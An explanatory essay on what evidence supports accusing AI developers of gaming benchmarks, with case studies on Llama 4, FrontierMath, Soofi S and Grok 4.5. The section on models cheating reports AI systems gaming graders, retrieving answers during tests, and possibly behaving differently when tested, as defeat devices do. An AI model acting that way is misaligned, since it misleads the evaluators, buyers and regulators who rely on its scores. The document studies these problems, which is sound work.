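# Evidential standards for publicly accusing an AI developer of evaluation gaming

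## What does an accusation of evaluation gaming assert?

An AI developer games an evaluation when it does something that raises a model's test score without a matching improvement in the ability the test is meant to measure. The accusation usually comes from evaluators, who are people or organizations outside the developer that test models or audit published results. "They gamed the benchmark" can mean that others could not reproduce a score, that the test questions were in the model's training data, or that the company lied. Evidence for one of these claims may be no evidence at all for another.

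### Benchmarks and the people who rely on them

A benchmark is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 real software bugs for a model to repair. A leaderboard ranks models by their scores. The training set is the material a model learns from. A held-out test set contains questions that the model's builders keep out of the training set so that the score reflects ability on unfamiliar problems.

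The two are hard to tell apart when developers train on much of the public internet, which includes many well-known benchmarks. Contamination, or exposure, means that test items or close variants are in a model's training data or within its reach during the test. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares the problem to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and the other with the answer key, and who cannot be told apart by score alone. An early warning came from GPT-4, which solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) cites this result as a sign of memorization. One remedy is to keep test data secret. In July 2026, the US standards agency NIST announced a testing programme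 that uses datasets developers cannot see, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

People outside AI laboratories also rely on benchmark scores. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) lists among the users buyers choosing a model for a job, operators and regulators judging whether a system is ready for use, and journalists reporting on progress. Branford and Kraft also interpret the EU AI Act's requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk systems as making benchmark results a condition of market entry. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) sought comments from procurement specialists and business decision-makers on its draft testing guidance, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Truong and colleagues mention the attention and investment that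 can follow a first-place ranking. Companies reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to top a single reasoning test, according to *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025).

### The main forms of gaming

The crudest way to game an evaluation is to train on the test items or close copies of them. In a milder version, the developer fills the training set with examples built to resemble the test.

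A developer can also submit a specially tuned version that differs from the model customers receive. Meta's former chief AI scientist said that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks. Hidden selection means reporting the best of several privately tested versions without saying how many there were.

A company can choose favourable settings and comparisons without tampering with the model. It can allow its own model more attempts per question than a rival's, or publish only the benchmarks on which its model does well. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined 139 model releases from 11 companies in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks the companies highlighted, 63.2% appeared in the announcements of only one company and 38.5% in only one release. This leaves companies plenty of room to select benchmarks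 that favour their models, though a company with a specialised product would also have honest reasons to report an unusual test.

The last form concerns safety tests, where the gain comes from looking harmless. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) takes its central term from the 2015 Volkswagen emissions case and defines a defeat device by three elements: something that detects the test, a concealed change in behaviour that depends on the detection, and a resulting gap between performance under test and in ordinary use.

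### Five levels of claim

Suppose that Larkspur, a fictional company, announces that its model Heron correctly answers 84% of the 1,000 questions in a public chemistry benchmark. A university group runs the same benchmark on Heron through Larkspur's paid service and gets 78%. Repeated runs differ by about a point, so chance does not explain the gap.

The group can now claim a *discrepancy*, meaning that the published score does not reproduce under the group's conditions. The discrepancy does not show how Larkspur arrived at 84%. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member network of government bodies, warns that evaluators may unknowingly test a degraded model. The host may have stored the model's numbers at lower precision to save money, the software that runs it may have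 a bug, or the provider may have changed a setting. The network tells evaluators to compare their early results with the developer's reported scores and to investigate any large difference. This procedure uses the developer's score to catch the evaluator's mistakes, whereas an accuser would treat the same six-point gap as evidence against the developer.

Next the group gives Heron the first half of each question. For 300 of them, the model produces the rest word for word, including misprints. This is good evidence of *exposure*, but it doesn't explain the discrepancy, because Heron had been exposed to the questions before both Larkspur's run and the university's. The headline "Score fails to reproduce because model trained on the test" would therefore give the wrong cause, even though both findings are true.

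Exposure to benchmark questions does not by itself show that a model's score was raised, because the effect varies widely. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) measured it by planting benchmark questions in training data and comparing the model's accuracy on those questions with its accuracy on others that had been held back. For a model of 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), trained on the amount of text that a standard rule recommends for its size, four repetitions of each question added about 15 percentage points, but further training on fresh text wore the advantage away. In a larger model, OLMo-7B, four repetitions added 17 points on average, and continuing for 13% of the remaining training time removed 87% of that gain, leaving roughly two points. A small model trained on five times the recommended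 amount of text forgot even questions it had seen 144 times. In a later replication, *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), the effect also faded but remained statistically significant at 144 repetitions. Whether exposure raised a commercial model's score therefore depends on how often the questions occurred in training and how early, which an outsider who discovers the exposure seldom knows.

*Inflation* is the part of a score that is due to exposure or selection and not to ability. To measure it, the university group needs a clean score for comparison. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) writes the quantity as a subtraction,

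$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}},$$

where the first term is the score awarded with the shortcut available and the second is the score without it. The paper computes the difference only where a repaired test or a paired comparison supplies a defensible second term. For Heron, the group writes 500 new questions on the same topics. Five other models score within a point of their old results, while Heron falls from 78% to 71%, which puts the inflation at about seven points, provided the new questions really are as hard for Heron as the old.

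Real comparisons are seldom this clear. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) matched tasks from SWE-bench Verified with bug fixes from the same software projects that were not in the benchmark. They then asked models to name the files that needed changing, given only the project's name and a description of the bug. In the 100 pairs that passed their screening, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the others. The 95% confidence interval for this 10-point difference ran from minus 3 to plus 23 points, so the data were compatible with no difference, and Yang and colleagues called the gap inconclusive. They add that even a clear gap could not have established that the benchmark scores were inflated, since benchmark tasks may differ from ordinary ones in ways that matching does not remove.

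*Responsibility* is the claim that Larkspur should have known about the inflation or disclosed it. From this claim on, the evidence has to concern the company, such as whether Larkspur searched its training data for the benchmark, what the search found, and who read the result before the announcement. Suppose the company filtered out exact copies but missed questions in translated forum posts. Whether that counts as negligence depends on what a careful developer would have done, and the field has no settled answer. Angulo and colleagues distinguish five kinds of contamination and argue that holding back a test set prevents only one of them. For example, a benchmark built from published case reports is compromised if the reports are in the training data, even if no test question leaked. In their audit of 41 developers' releases and evaluation papers, no document addressed all five kinds. (The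 two people who coded the documents often disagreed, so the finer percentages deserve little weight.) An evaluator who faults Larkspur for silence should therefore be ready to say which rule it broke and whether other developers follow it.

*Intent* is the claim that Larkspur meant to mislead. A careless company and a dishonest one can train the same model, so measuring Heron cannot show which kind of company Larkspur is. Proving intent requires internal messages, testimony, or a pattern of conduct that carelessness cannot explain. Even Branford and Kraft, harsh critics of the industry, concede that widespread intentional misconduct is "hard, if not impossible" to prove.

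When the accusation involves a specially tuned version or hidden selection, the evaluator doesn't need to show exposure, but has to establish which versions the developer tested and which one it released. Showing that the score was inflated still falls just as far short of showing intent.

### When the model does the cheating

Models now take shortcuts of their own during tests, and readers can easily mistake reports of this "cheating" for reports about the developer. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post for CAISI, Hamin and Edelman say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is supposed to measure and how its designers implemented it. They divide cheating into solution contamination, where the model finds the answer (such as by searching the web for a walkthrough), and grader gaming, where it satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the work. In CAISI's test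 records, successful cheating accounted for at least 0.1% to 0.3% of attempts on two public benchmarks and 4.8% on an internal one. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked had tried to cheat at least some of the time. The institute uses the word "cheating" "without necessarily implying deceptive intent".

A model's cheating can have an enormous effect on its result. METR, a non-profit evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and estimated its "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. As eWeek reported in *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. This is a serious problem for the measurement,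 but it is not evidence of gaming by OpenAI, because METR ran the test and published the difficulty.

A model's gaming of an evaluation counts as the developer's conduct when people at the company cause it to raise the score, or when they learn of it and publish the inflated score without disclosing it. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* argues that a defeat device, which makes a system behave differently in testing than in use, can emerge in current models without anyone engineering it. An accusation of intent would then be false even though the difference in behaviour was real.

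### False alarms and missed cases

Any test for gaming can flag a model wrongly or miss one it should flag. Its false positive rate is the probability that it flags a model that didn't do what it tests for, and its power is the probability that it flags one that did.

If 20 of 200 models are gamed, a test with a 5% false positive rate and 60% power would flag 12 of the gamed models and 9 of the 180 others, and miss 8 gamed models. Despite the low false positive rate, 9 of the 21 developers under suspicion, or 43%, would have done nothing wrong. A stricter threshold might lower the false positive rate to 1% and the power to 30%. The test would then flag 6 gamed models and about 2 that were not gamed, and miss 14 cases of gaming.

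An evaluator often knows neither rate. Yang and colleagues built a second probe, which scored whether a model could reproduce the key lines of a bug fix, and then had people check the scorer. When they compared DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers with the correct fixes, they found that the scorer had flagged two reproductions, both wrongly. They also could not show that it would catch enough genuine reproductions, so they rightly drew no conclusion from the probe. A negative result needs the same care. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' estimated abilities on benchmarks that laboratories had optimised for with their abilities on others, and found no statistically significant evidence of optimisation or selective reporting. How reassuring that is depends on how small an effect the comparison could have detected.

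### Who accuses, and what mistakes cost

Academics are free to publish but seldom have access to training data. Rival companies have skill and an obvious motive. According to *Cursor研究发现编程AI在基准测试中频繁“作弊”*, a machine-written brief by DoNews, Cursor, which sells its own coding model, reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved existing fixes for 63% of the problems it solved on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. After Cursor blocked the web and the projects' version history, also according to the brief, Opus fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%. The finding was about what models do in an open test environment, and a reader who took it for misconduct by Anthropic would have had to say the same of Cursor.

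Non-profit evaluators often depend on developers for access. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text because it drew on sensitive information. Government institutes have more authority but may have national interests at stake. UK AISI and CAISI jointly found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trails leading US models on cyber capability. This is an adverse finding, meaning a published result that reflects badly on a named developer, but not an allegation of gaming. Anonymous posters are the hardest to assess, because a poster could be an employee with the only direct evidence of intent or someone who made the story up.

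A wrong accusation can drive away a developer's customers and investors and damage its staff's reputations. The evaluator risks being sued and losing access, and the next evaluator with a sound case faces more scepticism. When gaming goes unreported, buyers pay for ability the system lacks, honest competitors fall in the rankings, and a regulator may clear a system based on a safety result that does not hold in use. The harm from a mistaken accusation also grows with the level of the claim. If the university group got Heron's discrepancy wrong because of a bad setting, it can rerun the test and post a correction within days, but a rerun would not undo the damage of wrongly calling Larkspur a fraud.

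## What happened when AI developers were accused?

Four cases between December 2024 and July 2026 show what evidence accusations of gaming rest on and how much of them holds up. In each case, the decisive evidence came from the developer, one of its senior staff or one of its partners, rather than from an outside test of a model's answers.

### Llama 4

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 and advertised a high rating for one of them, Llama 4 Maverick, on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The rating belonged to an experimental version tuned for chat, not the version people could download, and critics accused Meta of advertising one model and releasing another. Meta denied a more serious claim from anonymous posters, that it had trained Llama 4 on benchmark test sets.

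The evidence for the first accusation was much stronger than for the second. Anyone could check the first, because Meta's own announcement mentioned the experimental version. The second depended on the word of anonymous people.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes the rest of his remark, that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". This confirms the first accusation and extends it beyond the one leaderboard where critics had caught Meta. LeCun's quoted remarks don't confirm the second accusation, because they don't mention training on test questions, and a team can use different models for different benchmarks without doing that. Branford and Kraft's phrase "admitted manipulation" could refer to either accusation,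 and the admission came from LeCun, not the company.

LeCun is also a less direct witness than his job title suggests. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, LeCun had recently said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he may have been repeating what colleagues told him. He was also at odds with the company's new AI leadership and thought its whole approach was a dead end. LeCun said Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the generative AI group. A chief executive might do that after discovering a deception or after a failed launch, so the reaction is weak evidence about who knew what.

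In the end, the evidence supports a claim of responsibility. Meta chose which version to run on which benchmark, and a senior insider says the aim was better results. This is also some evidence of intent, but a team can want better results without wanting to deceive anyone, and Meta had labelled the version on the leaderboard. Nobody has established which versions ran on the other benchmarks or how many points the practice added. *The Benchmarks Game* (Emrani, 2025) recounts that Meta had also tried 27 private variants before the release, but that is a selection problem and requires different evidence. Support for the claim about test sets has not changed since April 2025.

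### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of exceptionally hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a research organization, had hired mathematicians to write the problems and had presented the benchmark as protected against gaming. By January 2025 critics had learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to it. Branford and Kraft recount that the two organizations had agreed to keep their partnership secret until o3's release. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems.

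OpenAI employees answered that FrontierMath was a strongly held-out evaluation set. Epoch AI described a further safeguard, a holdout set of problems that OpenAI could see without their solutions. Some versions of the accusation overstated OpenAI's access. Emrani, whose company sells evaluation tools, told a conference audience that OpenAI "got access to the entire dataset", and the published write-up of the talk corrects this.

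A holdout set makes some cheating detectable. If OpenAI had trained o3 on the solutions it possessed, the model should do better on those problems than on the ones whose solutions Epoch AI withheld. But this comparison could miss a moderate amount of inflation, because when a model solves a quarter of 50 holdout problems, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. The comparison is even less effective if a developer reads the problem statements and writes similar exercises for training, since this would raise the score on both sets.

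Epoch AI tested the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 and measured about 10%. The discrepancy with OpenAI's own result is large, but it has several innocent explanations. OpenAI had tested a different version of o3 in December, allowed it more computing time, and used a different set of problems.

On the evidence so far, critics showed that OpenAI had access and that both organizations had kept quiet about it. Neither fact shows that the model itself was exposed. Branford and Kraft go too far when they write that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". Emrani makes the better-supported claim that the arrangement weakens confidence even if everyone kept to the agreement. The arrangement also left OpenAI in an awkward position, because a company that kept a secret verbal promise has little proof afterwards that it did so. Epoch AI shares the blame for that, since an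 evaluator that takes a developer's money and agrees to stay silent can't easily vouch for the developer later.

### Soofi S and the rephrased test questions

Outsiders could search the training data of Soofi S, a 30-billion-parameter model that a German consortium of research institutes and companies released in July 2026. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) document the data source by source in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* and say that others could independently reconstruct about 99% of the mixture. Less than two weeks after the launch, the consortium had to confirm that people reading the data had found rephrased test questions from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, including some from its most demanding subset, GPQA Diamond (The Decoder, *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model*, 2026). Some of the questions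 were in English and some in machine-translated German.

The consortium had meant to train on rephrased benchmark questions, but not on those from GPQA. Part of its data, called QA-base, was supposed to contain paraphrases of the training portions of 25 benchmarks, which are the questions that a benchmark's creators publish for practice. Droste and colleagues compare this to what the makers of Olmo 3 did and to the benchmark-based synthetic data in Nvidia's Nemotron 3. But GPQA has no training portion. On Hugging Face, the site that hosts it, all its questions carry the default label "train", and the consortium's software selected questions by that label, so it took GPQA's test questions. The precedent from Nvidia and Olmo is a reasonable answer to objections about rephrasing practice questions, but it doesn't address the finding about GPQA.

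The exposure likely inflated the score to some extent. During training, the model's result on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, which is 22 more right answers out of 198. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture but different training data, got 33.8%. Droste and colleagues attribute the lead mainly to a late phase of training that was rich in reasoning material. QA-base was also part of that phase, so it is impossible to tell from the timing of the gain whether the model reasoned better or remembered questions. Bordt and colleagues found that models lose the benefit of exposure as they train on fresh text, but this phase made up roughly the last quarter of training, so little fresh text followed.

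Still, the 11-point rise does not measure how much the GPQA score was inflated, because the model improved on other tests too. According to The Decoder, the gain on GPQA looked like the others, with no sudden jump to warn the team. An evaluator who had only the score curve would have seen nothing wrong either. The consortium removed GPQA from the averages of all 16 models in the comparison, and the ranking stayed the same. This eliminated GPQA's effect on the ranking but did not show how much of the GPQA score was genuine. Ellamind, a company that had kept its own test data secret, confirmed the model's results in a separate evaluation, but it belongs to the consortium.

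The best evidence against intent is that the consortium's follow-up audit found the same mistake with three more benchmarks, TruthfulQA, BLiMP and Inverse Scaling, none of which it had used to evaluate Soofi S. A team that wanted to inflate its results would have gained nothing from training on tests it didn't report. Soofi S was certainly exposed to test questions, and its scores were probably inflated, but nothing supports a charge of fraud. The consortium has accepted that its own software caused the error, and it now checks training data against the test questions instead of trusting labels.

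Nicolas Flores-Herr of the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, one of the participants, called the incident proof that the open approach works. That is fair, since outsiders could not have found the questions if the consortium had kept the data to itself. But openness also makes a developer easier to accuse. If a company with secret training data had trusted the same misleading label, outsiders would have been far less likely to discover it. A simple count of exposure findings would therefore make the most open developers look worst.

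### Grok 4.5 and CursorBench

The exposure of Grok 4.5 became public because one of its makers announced it. Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI released the model on 8 July 2026, having trained it with Cursor, which makes a programming tool and runs a benchmark called CursorBench. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), SpaceXAI had recently acquired Cursor. Cursor therefore owned the test, helped develop the model, and was part of the company selling it.

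Cursor said in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that an earlier snapshot of its codebase had accidentally been included in the training data. It said this gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on CursorBench, but "the exact impact is unclear". Cursor also said it had removed the data for future models and was working on a larger update to the benchmark. The announcement left out the CursorBench score.

Cursor was less strict elsewhere. The caption to the model's results on Cursor's product page, *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*, names CursorBench as one of four benchmarks. Cursor apparently also kept the model in the public leaderboard for version 3.2 of the test and warned readers about its advantage in a note below the table. Publishing a score with a warning is defensible, though people are more likely to repeat the score than the warning.

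The newsletter handyai (2026) soon exaggerated the disclosure in *Model Drop*. It accepted that the exposure was an accident and gave Cursor credit for owning up, but it also told readers that the training set had "memorized the answers" and that the model had "aced" the benchmark, neither of which Cursor had said. A model that has already seen a snapshot of the codebase will presumably find its way around more easily in the tasks, which Cursor explains come from real sessions with its tool, but a snapshot is not a set of answers. The newsletter also pointed out that Grok 4.5 scored 62% on the coding benchmark DeepSWE when the provider ran it and 53% in a neutral setting, and concluded that none of the launch's charts deserved the benefit of the doubt any longer. But the first figure came from version 1.0 and the second from version 1.1, so a harder test could explain some or all of the gap.

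Cursor's statement establishes that Grok 4.5 was exposed to the old benchmark tasks, and Cursor concedes that this inflated the model's score by an unknown amount. Cursor says the exposure was accidental, which is believable because the training data included trillions of tokens (word fragments) from Cursor, but no independent party has confirmed it. The later CursorBench 4.0 ranking includes Grok 4.6 and 4.7 but omits Grok 4.5, so readers can't use the new tasks to estimate how large the old advantage was. If a developer that reports its own mistake attracts the same charges as one that hides it, other developers have less reason to disclose theirs.

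### How often do developers overstate their scores?

These four cases became known because something had gone wrong, so they can't show how common overstatement is. Epoch AI examined that question more evenly by comparing developers' published GPQA Diamond scores with its own measurements. For each of eight developers, it used the best-performing model it had tested among those released between 2023 and 2025.

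| Model | Reported score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
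| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in Epoch AI's own score. For each model, Epoch AI divided the difference by the standard error and checked whether the result was too large to attribute to chance, using the usual 5% threshold. None of the results came close to that threshold. Llama 4 Maverick has the largest overstatement, and a gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about 32% of the time. (Mistral had published no GPQA result, so its "reported" score is a third party's figure that the company endorsed.) Epoch AI also checked whether developers had raised their scores by having a model answer each question many times and taking the most common answer. It found no evidence of this and concluded that systematic overstatement seems to be rare.

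The numbers rule out large and general exaggeration on this benchmark. Averaged over the eight models, the reported scores are only 0.7 points above Epoch AI's, which is within the margin of error. The numbers are much less informative about any single developer. With a standard error of 2.8 points, the test flags a published score only if it is at least about 5.5 points above Epoch AI's, and it would detect a 3-point overstatement only about one time in five. Part of this weakness is avoidable. The standard errors appear to include variation from the choice of benchmark questions, even though the developers and Epoch AI used the same ones. If developers published their models' answers, comparing them with Epoch AI's question by question would reveal smaller gaps.

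Eight developers are also a small sample from which to conclude that overstating is rare. Even if nearly a third of all developers were overstating, a test that never missed a case could find none among eight chosen at random. Epoch AI picked each developer's strongest model on a single well-known benchmark rather than choosing at random. Others could easily check a false figure on that benchmark, and Epoch AI warns that the result may not carry over to other benchmarks. For instance, Maverick's ordinary result on GPQA is not evidence about the version that Meta entered on the leaderboard.

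The comparison can find only discrepancies, so a model exposed to the questions before both runs could still pass, and Soofi S very probably would have passed.

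## How can an honest developer end up with a suspicious score?

A developer that did nothing improper can still publish a score that outsiders fail to reproduce, or release a model that recites test questions. Some innocent causes lie in how the company trained the model, others in how someone tested it. Many leave traces that look like deliberate gaming, so an evaluator needs to know what else could have produced them.

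### Copies of the test on the public web

People post benchmark questions in forums, papers and code repositories, and a developer that trains on web text collects them along with everything else. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a training corpus, searched about 62 million documents for text from nine well-known benchmarks and found it in 243, nearly half of which contained questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU. That is only about four documents in a million, but at the same rate a billion documents would include almost 4,000 with benchmark text.

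The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI helped create in 2024. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three models (OpenAI's own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) for up to 15 turns about each bug. Because GPT-5 had access to the correct fix, a second model checked that it had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced fixes or details of the task descriptions for some bugs.

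The published examples vary in strength as evidence. GPT-5.2 produced the right fix after a hint that nearly described it. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word, but the fix had deleted that comment, so Claude could have learned it from older versions of the software. Gemini's example is the strongest, because Gemini gave the bug description and the fix, with line numbers, from the task's identifier alone. But the identifier includes the project's name and the number of the original code change on GitHub, so Gemini may have learned the material from GitHub without seeing the benchmark.

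OpenAI's evidence therefore supports the claim that three companies' models were exposed to benchmark tasks, and ordinary training on open-source code is enough to explain that exposure. OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks each model could recite, so readers can't rank the companies. It also reported no comparison with similar bug fixes outside the benchmark, which the models might recite just as well.

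If a model picked up benchmark questions from copies on the web, it should also have memorized questions from benchmarks its developer never reports, and rival models should have memorized many of the same ones. A developer that planted questions would have reason to focus on the benchmarks it advertises and to add the questions late in training, when the model has less time to forget them. The training data and the records of who added what would usually show which happened, but outsiders rarely see either.

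Some benchmark creators add a "canary", a unique string of characters that marks a document to be left out of training. *Reasons to care about canary strings* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both reproduce one. This seems to contradict Anthropic's statement that it removed documents with canaries from Opus 4.5's training data, but Anthropic also warns that oddly formatted documents can get past its filters. Canaries also appear in blog posts about evaluations, so a model's ability to reproduce one is evidence of an imperfect filter but only weak evidence that the model saw the test questions.

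### Inherited data and reworded questions

Developers sometimes start from another company's model. Cursor, for example, built Composer 2.5 from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, according to gentic.news. Any test questions in Moonshot's training data would have affected Composer before Cursor began training it. An evaluator can check for this by running the same probe on the parent model. If only the later model shows signs of exposure to the questions, the exposure probably happened after the second developer began its own training.

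Shared datasets carry the same risk. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, in the open training data of the model Olmo 3. Any developer who reused that data before the Olmo team fixed the error would have trained on the puzzles too. The Olmo team reported ZebraLogic scores, but it probably didn't mean to cheat, since it published the data that contained the puzzles.

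The usual filters look for runs of identical words, so they miss paraphrases and translations. Anthropic's filter for long questions, for instance, discards a document if it shares more than 40% of its 20-token sequences with a test. Spiesberger and colleagues tried several such filters on "semantic duplicates", training examples that teach the solution to a test question in different words. No filter caught more than 6.5% of them. A developer can therefore filter its data conscientiously and still miss rephrased questions like the GPQA items in Soofi S.

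Anthropic reported an example from its own model in the November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a document on the model's testing. A question from AIME, an American mathematics competition, asked for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. The model arrived at 27,903 and 32,768, then gave their sum as 237, which is the correct answer to the question but not the sum of those two numbers. Anthropic concluded that the model had probably memorized the answer, and it found rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers in the training data despite its efforts to remove them. Deliberate training on the answers could have produced the same result. The evidence in Anthropic's favor is that it filtered the training data, looked for what the filters had missed and reported what it found.

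A developer can go further and measure the effect of the overlap. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) rescored its models without the test items that shared 13 consecutive words with the training data. It also deleted the overlapping 0.13% of the training corpus and trained a new model from scratch. Outsiders can't do this to a commercial model. The paper goes too far in concluding that a model trained on the cleaned data cannot have memorized the test, because paraphrases survive this procedure too.

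Synthetic data, which one model writes to train another, can contain test questions even when nobody asks for them. If a developer requests a thousand hard physics problems from a model that has memorized a benchmark, the model may reproduce parts of it. The problems look new, so the developer has no obvious reason to distrust them. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for its predecessor and didn't disclose which model wrote them, so outsiders can't check whether that model had memorized a benchmark. The developer's prompts are the best evidence. A request for physics problems is innocent, but a request to reword the questions of a named benchmark needs explaining.

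### Practice that raises scores without a leak

Some benchmarks come with a training portion, published for developers to use. Training on it breaks no rule, but it can raise the score a lot. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of 250 puzzles from the reasoning benchmark MuSR and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the puzzles the model had never seen rose from 66% to 87%, as much as on the puzzles it had trained on. Its results on a related set of detective puzzles didn't improve, but they were close to chance to begin with, so this is weak evidence that the skill was narrow.

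An evaluator who saw a jump in a benchmark score might suspect that the developer had trained on a stolen test set. If the developer trained only on the benchmark's training portion, the model should do equally well on new questions in the same format and should be unable to recite the official test questions. The developer could still have misled readers by presenting the score as performance on an unfamiliar kind of task, so it ought to disclose that it trained on the benchmark's training portion.

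The line is harder to draw when developers train on similar problems from elsewhere. Every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python exercises, has at least one semantic duplicate in the Olmo 3 data. One example is a function that flattens a nested list, and no developer could remove all such functions from a model's training data without making the model worse at programming. The benefit can also extend beyond the duplicated benchmark. Training on duplicates of MBPP problems raised Olmo 3's score on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, from 55% to 67%.

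Spiesberger and colleagues also tested what they regard as a realistic amount of duplication, four duplicates of each test item per 10,000 training examples. This added 10 to 11 points on unseen MuSR puzzles in three models. Accidental duplication would probably add less. They took the rate from MBPP, whose simple exercises have unusually many lookalikes, and applied it to 125 MuSR puzzles at once, so the duplicates made up 5% of the fine-tuning data. Few developers would end up with that much of one puzzle type without looking for it. The researchers, however, consider the contamination they study "likely accidental rather than adversarial".

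An evaluator can vary the questions to see how narrow the skill is. Angulo and colleagues recommend deciding in advance on changes that should not matter, such as new names, different numbers or an irrelevant clause, and reporting the score with and without them. A large drop means the model relied on familiar patterns, but it doesn't show whether the developer chose the practice material with the benchmark in mind.

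### Different settings and broken tests

Two honest testers can get different scores from the same model. When Anthropic regraded the same answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 on a web research benchmark, using its own instructions to the grading model, the score rose from 70.1% to 72.9%. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line, a shortage of memory made results vary by up to 13% until Anthropic doubled the memory limits. A larger token budget, more attempts or better tools can also change a score, and a fault at the company hosting the model can lower an outsider's result.

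Sometimes the evaluator's settings are the unusual ones. CAISI, the US government's testing center, admits in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that it ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not make clear which was right, and CAISI noticed the difference only when it read transcripts that other evaluators had posted. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports results on 484 of the 500 tasks. Epoch AI also substantially upgraded its testing software in February 2026, so its scores from before and after the upgrade may not be comparable.

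If settings explain a gap, it should shrink when the evaluator copies the developer's configuration, and the same change should also affect other companies' models. It would be more suspicious if a company gave its own model a generous budget, tested rivals with a small one and didn't disclose the difference. Anthropic avoided this problem by applying its new grading instructions to GPT-5 too.

Mistakes in a benchmark can distort scores just as badly. One test marked "5 dollars" wrong because its answer key said "$5", according to Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025). After researchers corrected one benchmark, the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest place to second place. Someone who saw only the new ranking might suspect DeepSeek of gaming the benchmark. Errors can also earn a model points it doesn't deserve. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* describes a web-browsing test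 that accepted "45 + 8 minutes" when the right answer was 63 minutes.

OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 often failed, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked hard tasks; the 82 flawed tasks are about 16% of all 500. Many had tests that rejected correct solutions, for example because they required a function name that wasn't in the instructions. A model that passes such a test may have seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning referred to the software version that had introduced a setting missing from the instructions. But an experienced programmer might also know that from the release notes.

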